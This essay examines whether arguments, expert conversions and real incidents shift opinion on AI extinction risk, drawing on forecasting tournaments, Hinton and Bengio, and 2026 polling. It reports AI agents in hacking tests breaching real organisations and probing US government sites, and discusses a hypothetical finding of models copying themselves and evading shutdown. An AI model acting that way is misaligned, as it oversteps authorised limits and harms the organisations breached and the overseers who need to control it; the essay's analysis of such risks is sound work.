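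None of the concerned participants raised their estimates, and six lowered them. Three of those six explained that governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. One had halved an estimate of 60%, partly because of a public statement by most of the field's leading figures. A successful warning can therefore lower the estimates of people who already believe it, because they expect the world to respond.

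Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each side's summary of the other's best arguments closely matched what the other side had written, though some participants still complained of being misunderstood. Academics who collaborate with their opponents report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had shifted their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. But academics usually run new studies together, which gives both sides new evidence, while the forecasters mostly exchanged existing arguments.

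The Institute chose sceptics who had already discussed AI for months in the tournament and still gave extinction less than a 1% chance, so anyone persuaded during those months would not have qualified. The project is good evidence that some careful people can hear the whole case and reject it, but it can't show how many would.

### What would change their minds?

Both groups proposed events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. They then said how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if it happened. In one such event, METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

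| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: estimate if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's finding | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
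| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

(Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The figures are group medians, so the figures in a row may come from different people.)

The sceptics said METR's finding would multiply their estimate by ten. They were willing to respond to demonstrations, though theory had not moved them. But they started so low that even two deadly AI disasters would leave their estimate at 1.3%.

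The concerned group's estimate after two disasters is lower than the 25% they began with, perhaps because they thought disasters would frighten governments into acting. But their median was 37% in a ten-minute version of the question with slightly different wording, so the answers of these 11 people are weak evidence.

For each group, the most informative event by 2030 would be a change of mind among people it already trusts. The sceptics would move part of the way towards other superforecasters' new view, but would ignore the safety researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likely reason is that a trusted person who changes their mind has probably learned something new, although people may also just want to agree with their peers. If sceptics mostly wait for other sceptics to change their minds, the first few to do so could matter a great deal.

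Some often-debated events, including faster American economic growth and a law requiring tests of AI systems before release, would have made no difference to the median member of either group. Learning by 2030 what METR had found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

The gap closes so slowly partly because a sceptic can't expect to be persuaded without contradicting her current estimate. If she thought there was a 20% chance that she would later put the risk at 1%, her estimate today would have to be at least 20% of 1%, or 0.2%. If her estimate is 0.1%, she can think there is at most a 10% chance that she will become that worried. She could still change her mind, because things she considers unlikely can happen.

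### Sooner, but more dangerous?

Some advances in AI have since surprised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks the 2022 predictions that have come due. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

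This is a weaker reason to trust the experts about extinction than it may seem, because across all 38 questions that had been settled, including some about energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with how high a person put the long-term risks. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, which supports the sceptics' habit of expecting the world to change slowly, although that expectation was wrong on the AI questions.

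*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares a panel's answers, given nine months apart, to a question about how much AI would matter by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer.

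The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that outperforms nearly all professionals at work that isn't mainly physical. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. There are no earlier answers to this question for comparison, and the superforecasters on this panel aren't necessarily the sceptics of 2023.

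People can expect powerful AI sooner without expecting it to be dangerous. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Superforecasters were also the group whose view of AI's importance rose most. Someone can expect a good outcome and still see a serious chance of disaster. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, which asked about disaster separately.

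The 2023 project shows how little a change in timelines might do. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires AI that outperforms humans in most economically important kinds of thinking. Then:

chance of catastrophe by 2100 = chance of such AI by 2100 × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%. Their final risk estimates were 0.12% and 20%, which implies that if powerful AI does arrive, the sceptics put the risk at about 0.13% and the concerned group at about 23%. Convincing the sceptics that powerful AI was certain would therefore raise their estimate from 0.12% to 0.13%. News that it was coming in five years might raise their estimate further, because there would be less time to prepare, but only if they thought the preparations mattered.

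People who worry about AI revise their timelines too, in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who study AI's future, moved their forecasts for AGI later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Those revisions alone don't show whether they changed their minds about how dangerous AI is.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the most famous people to have changed their minds about AI risk. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI. In the spring of 2023, both began to warn publicly that AI could threaten humanity.

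Hinton had known the central argument for years, but had thought the danger was more than half a century away. At a scientific meeting described in *The New Yorker* in 2015, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading voice on AI risk, that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". Asked whether people could control such a system, he replied that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

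When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He gave two reasons in other interviews that month. A Google language model had explained why a joke was funny, even though the model was far simpler than a brain. He had also come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains, because many copies of a model can share whatever one of them learns. He changed his mind partly because he saw what a system could do and partly because he thought about why it could do it.

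Bengio had also heard the argument by 2016, when he told *MIT Technology Review* that he worried more about people misusing AI than about computers taking over the world. A year later he endorsed the Asilomar principles, one of which calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks from AI. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take only a few years or decades. In an essay the next month, he wrote that researchers find it emotionally hard to accept that their own work could do great harm.

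Both accounts suggest that knowing the argument for years had little visible effect until a working system made it seem urgent. That knowledge may still have prepared them for the system, as years of reading prepared the founder of PauseAI US for ChatGPT.

Memories of what changed a person's mind are unreliable because people tend to pick one striking moment and forget the conversations around it. What Hinton said in 2015 is consistent with his 2023 recollection of his old timeline, but nothing similar can confirm that the joke mattered as much as he says, and he might have changed his mind that year without it.

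Choosing famous converts as examples is a bigger problem. Newspapers interviewed Hinton because he had changed his mind, and nobody interviewed the thousands of researchers who tried ChatGPT and didn't change theirs. LeCun knew the same science and had seen the same systems, and Field cites him as still putting the risk below 1% in December 2023. The sceptics in the Institute's project were debating AI in the weeks when Hinton went public, just after the release of GPT-4, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 points. The cases of Hinton and Bengio show that a working system can change an expert's mind, but they are almost no evidence of how often that happens.

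### Rejecting a premise

A sceptic can reply that there is nothing to explain. An argument gives people reason to believe its conclusion only if they accept its premises, so someone who rejects a premise is right to remain unconvinced, however often they hear the argument.

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four questions that divide the two groups: how soon AI will be far more capable than people at everything relevant, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger. Suppose a catastrophe requires the worrying answer to all four. Someone who gives each worrying answer a 71% chance, given the ones before it, would put the chance of catastrophe at about 25%, while someone who gives each an 18% chance would put it at about 0.1%. These numbers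 are invented, but they show how moderate disagreements about each question can produce a 250-fold disagreement about the conclusion.

One concerned participant applied the same reasoning to survival, which they argued also requires many things to go right. If any one of several failures would be fatal, each additional step that survival depends on makes disaster more likely. The two sides then disagree about which list of steps is right, and repeating either list won't settle the disagreement.

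They also disagree about what counts as evidence. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, which have often been wrong, and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both starting points are reasonable, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to use, as in Gethin and Nia's disagreement about the company.

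Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate suggests poor judgement about other people. But someone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet would also give low short-term forecasts and high long-term ones.

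A person can reasonably reject a premise only if they would accept it on better evidence. The sceptics in the project met this standard better than most people do in arguments, because they wrote down what would change their views and by how much. A sceptic who says that AI systems are just tools, but can't name anything an AI system might do that would change their mind, has a weaker claim to be reasonable. So does a worried person who sees every quiet year as merely a delay before disaster.

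The sceptics remained unconvinced about extinction, but they weren't complacent. One said a 1% risk is a high risk. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity than to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. A campaigner who wants that person's support for a safety law could skip the argument about which number is right and ask the sceptic what the law should say.

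## Do real AI incidents move opinion more than warnings do?

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would change their views far more than 80 hours of argument had. In the summer of 2026, AI systems broke into several organisations' computers, and the news reached far more people than any experiment has. When American pollsters repeated some of their earlier questions afterwards, most answers about AI in general had changed little. Worry about AI in daily life had risen much more in the year before the break-ins than it did after them.

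### Smoke and fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, thinks nobody should wait for an event that convinces everyone. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. If each student in a group of three had been as likely to respond as a student alone, less than 2% of the groups would have done nothing.

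Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each tried to seem calm while checking how the others reacted, so they all saw a room full of calm people. A fire alarm solves this problem, although it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so the warning is common knowledge and leaving the building is no more embarrassing than staying.

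Yudkowsky expects many signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close, but he thinks they will always be open to dispute, so none will serve as an alarm. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.

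People can also explain away impressive results. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a machine could play superb chess without much general intelligence. A sceptic can argue that the next achievement doesn't require much general intelligence either.

Most members of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He took this as a sign that their confidence about the coming decades didn't rest on any worked-out forecast. However, this is only one anecdote, and it comes from a critic of the panel.

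One reader of the essay replied that people obey fire alarms partly because they practised fire drills at school. On this view, people could choose an AI milestone in advance and practise responding to it. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could be such a milestone if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems have since reached gold-medal level, but there was no such agreement.

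Another reader hoped for an "AI Chernobyl", such as an AI virus attacking a nuclear power station, that would change public attitudes immediately. The hope behind such warning shots is that a limited accident will frighten people while they can still act. Such an accident wouldn't necessarily show that AGI is near, because a fairly unintelligent system could cause one. A much more capable system could also win a medal without hurting anybody.

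The break-ins of 2026 are therefore a better test of the hope for a warning shot than of Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns what people believe about one another as well as about AI. To test his claim, pollsters would need to ask people how worried they think everyone else is, but the 2026 polls described here report only people's own views.

### July to September 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3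 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August.

New warnings followed in early September, when a researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

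Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). At the White House on 29 September, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed an accord on safety principles, including work with independent auditors. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes the principles as voluntary, with no stated consequences for a company that ignores them.

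### Three points in a month

In a September poll by Reuters and the polling company Ipsos, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. According to the Straits Times, this was the highest share since the question was introduced in March. On what appears to be the same question, Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) reports that 35% saw a negative effect, 10% saw a positive one, and most saw a mixed one.

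A rise of 3 points could easily be due to chance. The September poll questioned 1,277 people, and a different 1,277 would have given slightly different answers. Its published margin of error is 3 points either way. The margin for a change between two polls is wider, because both polls can be wrong, and in opposite directions. If the August poll was the same size and both were simple random samples, then:

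margin for the change = 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) = 0.038

The number 1.96 sets the margin wide enough to cover 95% of chance differences. Even if nobody had changed their mind, two polls of this size would differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time. The change would have to exceed about 3.8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The true threshold is probably slightly above 4 points, because adjusting the samples to match the population adds some error.

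Reuters and Ipsos would need about 4,000 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 36% to 39%. A record high is also weak evidence of a rise. If they had asked the question once a month from March to September, the last of the seven readings would have had a one-in-seven chance of being the highest even if opinion had never changed.

The polls were also badly timed for measuring the effect of the July break-in. By August, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and Anthropic had disclosed breaches of its own, so the 36% may already include some of the effect. The resignation and Amodei's essay came shortly before the September poll, so if the 3-point rise is real, warnings may have caused it.

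### The earlier rise

A Quinnipiac University poll question provides a better baseline. In April 2025, 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good, and 38% thought the opposite (Barron, *Quinnipiac Poll*, 2025). By March 2026, 55% expected more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). With samples of 1,562 and 1,397, the margin of error for the change is about 4 points, so the 11-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

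By then, the share with no opinion had fallen from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good than harm had fallen by 4 points. Many of the new pessimists may therefore have previously had no opinion, although these totals can't show how individuals changed their views.

When Quinnipiac asked again in September, after the break-ins, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the September release, describes this as little changed. If the sample was about as large as in March, the margin of error for the change is about 4.7 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. The summer's incidents and warnings together could have had a small effect, but a rise as large as the earlier one is very unlikely.

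A question about daily life may miss worry about extinction, though. Dilys might hear that AI agents broke into a company she doesn't use and still expect AI to help with the garden centre's accounts. In early October 2026, Reuters and Ipsos asked a question closer to AI risk, and 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Reuters reports that the share was roughly the same in August 2025. In May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The comparison with 2023 is rough because that poll covered all adults and its wording may have differed.

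The answers may have stayed level because the question doesn't measure how likely people think the threat is. Dilys would agree that AI could threaten humankind whether she put the chance at 2% or 10%, so a fivefold rise in her estimate wouldn't change her answer. The two readings are also 14 months apart, so worry could have fallen and then recovered between them.

In the same two surveys, however, the share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% to 57%. Some of that rise could be a response to real events. Birnbaum, in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, mentions reports from before mid-March that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

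| Repeated question | Source | Readings | What the readings can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 | A large rise before the break-ins and none detected after |
| Is AI having a negative effect on society? | The Straits Times | 36% in August 2026, 39% in September 2026 | A rise small enough to be chance |
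| Could AI get out of control and risk humankind's future? | Reuters | Roughly 62% in August 2025, 62% in October 2026 | No clear change over 14 months |
| Should the government avoid using AI to choose military targets? | Reuters | 49% in August 2025, 57% in October 2026 | A rise that may have begun before the break-ins |

Other surveys also found growing pessimism, but their timing makes them less useful. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly four in ten in 2026, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup (2026), which runs this survey with Bentley University, says attitudes had been improving for the previous two years. Because the survey is done only once a year, it can't show whether opinion changed before or after July.

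CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* reports that in June, before the Hugging Face attack, 73% of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) describes a public that was already pessimistic in February.

*AI Topline* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, gives results from the center's first survey of 2026, conducted in February and March. It found that 42% of Americans expected AI's effect on the country over ten years to be negative and 17% expected it to be positive. The center repeated its main questions between 16 June and 19 July, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That second survey ended three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so almost all the answers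 came before the disclosure and could serve as a baseline for a third survey.

Worry about jobs may explain much of the rise before the summer. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Some people may also have formed a low opinion of AI from using it, since the share who had used it to research something they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% over the same period.

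The earlier rise therefore shows only that opinion about AI can shift by 11 points in a year without a famous accident, not that repeated warnings about extinction work. A person might grow gloomier with each piece of bad news, such as a layoff at a cousin's firm, a chatbot's bad advice or a plan for a noisy data centre nearby.

### How worried are people now?

Pollsters also asked new questions in September and October 2026. The answers show how worried people were then, but not whether the incidents had made them more worried.

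CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. Most worried that AI systems would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely. In a Quinnipiac poll later that month, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

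In an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

This pattern makes sense if people recognized that the break-ins are excellent evidence that AI can hack into computers but much weaker evidence that it will cause human extinction. Suppose Gethin thinks there was a 60% chance of such a break-in by 2026 if AI will eventually cause human extinction and a 50% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so his estimate of the chance of extinction rises from 5% to about 6%. He could believe the whole story and still give a pollster much the same answer about extinction. The October poll can't show whether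 people reasoned this way, because it measured their views only after the break-ins.

Comparing polls that ask different questions can make it look as if opinion has surged. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI's effect on society was negative, and in the October ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society. The Reuters/Ipsos poll let people avoid taking a side, and about half did. In the ABC poll, 42% said AI was good for society and hardly anyone avoided choosing, so many people with mixed views must have picked a side.

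The figures on extinction have the same problem. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 33% in the ABC poll is 6 points higher, but this may not be a real rise, because the first poll asked voters whether extinction was likely and the ABC poll asked adults whether the risk was high. Someone who puts the chance at 10% might reasonably say that extinction is unlikely and that the risk is high.

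In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't name it, which leaves about 2% who thought so and did. So about 7% of the voters who thought extinction was likely ranked AI among their top two issues, hardly more than the 6% of voters overall.

After the break-ins, many people were following the subject and favoured restrictions. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, and 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring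 AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

Support for rules was also high before the summer. In August 2025, 68% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI to keep the public safe, according to Ipsos's *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The questions differ too much to show whether support has grown. How much AI matters in elections may have changed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% of people preferred candidates who support stricter controls on AI. But people can prefer such candidates and still vote based on another issue, such as the price of petrol, so pollsters would have to repeat Jain's question about the top two issues to find out whether AI's importance to voters has changed.

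### Incidents and warnings together

Even if one of these measures had jumped in September, researchers couldn't have said whether the break-ins or the warnings caused it, because people heard about both at the same time. Someone who read about the resignation probably also read about the Hugging Face attack, because journalists used each story to explain the other. The incidents may also have partly caused the warnings. If so, removing the effect of the warnings from the analysis would also remove some of the effect of the incidents.

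Most people also learned of the break-ins from someone with an opinion about them. Dilys can't inspect Hugging Face's computers herself. She might hear a researcher on the radio call the attack a preview of something worse, then hear that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" (The Pulse of NH).

Other news could also have affected opinion, so a rise between June and October might have had nothing to do with rogue agents. CNA describes a wave of job cuts attributed to AI, including 17% of the staff at the software firm Intuit. Data centres were driving up electricity bills, and candidates were campaigning on AI before the November elections.

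Researchers could separate some of these causes by randomly assigning people to read a plain account of a break-in, a warning that mentions no incident, both, or neither. Comparing the groups would show how much each text changes opinion and whether a warning is more persuasive alongside an incident. But by October 2026 many participants would already have heard about the Hugging Face attack, so the account would only remind them of it. The researchers would do better to write the questionnaire now and use it in the first days after the next incident.

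A survey that interviews different people every day would also help. At 200 interviews a day, it would reach 2,000 people in the ten days before a disclosure and another 2,000 in the ten days after, which gives roughly a three in four chance of detecting a 4-point jump. Between 16 and 26 July 2026, there had been a break-in but not yet the resignation or Amodei's essay, so a jump in those days would have been better evidence for the effect of an incident than anything in the monthly polls.

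An incident may also influence decision-makers without much affecting the public. Within three months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and six companies had signed the White House accord. Both could have been responses to alarm among executives and officials, even if voters were no more worried than before. They could also have been attempts to avoid stricter rules. Reuters notes that Congress had not agreed on any law and that most voters thought neither it nor the Trump administration was taking AI risk seriously enough.

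### Fukushima

Surveys on nuclear power show how a much larger accident can affect opinion. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

Within a month of the accident, WIN-Gallup International, an association of polling companies, had surveyed people in 47 countries. It reported that support for nuclear energy had fallen from 62% to 39% in Japan and from 57% to 49% across all the countries. But the "before" figures came from asking people afterwards what they used to think, a task similar to the one Wilson's readers faced.

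GlobeScan, a research company working for the BBC, asked the same question about nuclear power in 2005 and 2011, so its comparison doesn't depend on people remembering their earlier views.

| Country | Opposed to building new reactors, 2005 | Opposed to building new reactors, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 73% | 90% |
| France | 66% | 83% |
| Russia | 61% | 83% |
| Japan | 76% | 84% |

In Britain, support for new reactors rose from 33% to 37%, and in the United States it hardly changed. Other things could also have affected opinion over those six years, so Fukushima may not explain the whole rise in opposition elsewhere. Still, people in different countries saw the same explosions on television, and their opinions changed by very different amounts. The rise in opposition in Japan looks small partly because most people there already opposed new reactors.

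Gallup found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in early March 2011, days before the Fukushima accident, and the same share favoured it a year later. Pew, which asked about promoting the use of nuclear power, found a temporary drop. Support fell from 47% in October 2010 to 39% just after the accident, then recovered to 44% by March 2012. Gallup's measure later fell to 44% in 2016, when fuel was cheap and there had been no new accident, but it was back above 60% by 2025.

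For *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Visschers and Siegrist (2013) questioned the same 790 people in Switzerland five months before the Fukushima accident and again directly after it. On average, people accepted and trusted nuclear power less after the accident, but those who had trusted it more beforehand still tended to trust it more.

Governments also reacted differently. Germany shut its oldest reactors within days, and its parliament voted that summer to close the rest by 2022. Britain kept its plans to build new ones. Germany's anti-nuclear movement had been large since the 1970s, so many voters and politicians there already had a way to interpret the accident and a policy to respond with. Decades of warnings may have made the accident more persuasive in Germany, although comparing two countries can't establish this.

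AI has had no incident comparable to Fukushima, which showed that reactors in a rich, technically advanced country could melt down, as opponents had warned. The Hugging Face attack forced nobody to leave home, and it showed only a small part of what people who fear extinction have warned about. The weak response in 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a much stronger response to a deadlier AI accident.

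Japanese opinion kept changing long after the explosions at Fukushima. Pew found that 44% of Japanese people wanted to reduce the country's reliance on nuclear power in spring 2011, and 70% did a year later. During that year they heard repeatedly about contaminated food, families who couldn't go home and official mistakes. Some of this was new evidence and some was repetition, so even Fukushima's effect on opinion can't be attributed to people hearing about the accident once.

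The change lasted for about a decade. In polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, opponents of restarting Japan's reactors outnumbered supporters until February 2023, when 51% were in favour and 42% against. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up fuel prices the year before, so some people may have changed their minds because they wanted cheaper electricity, even though they were still as afraid of a meltdown.
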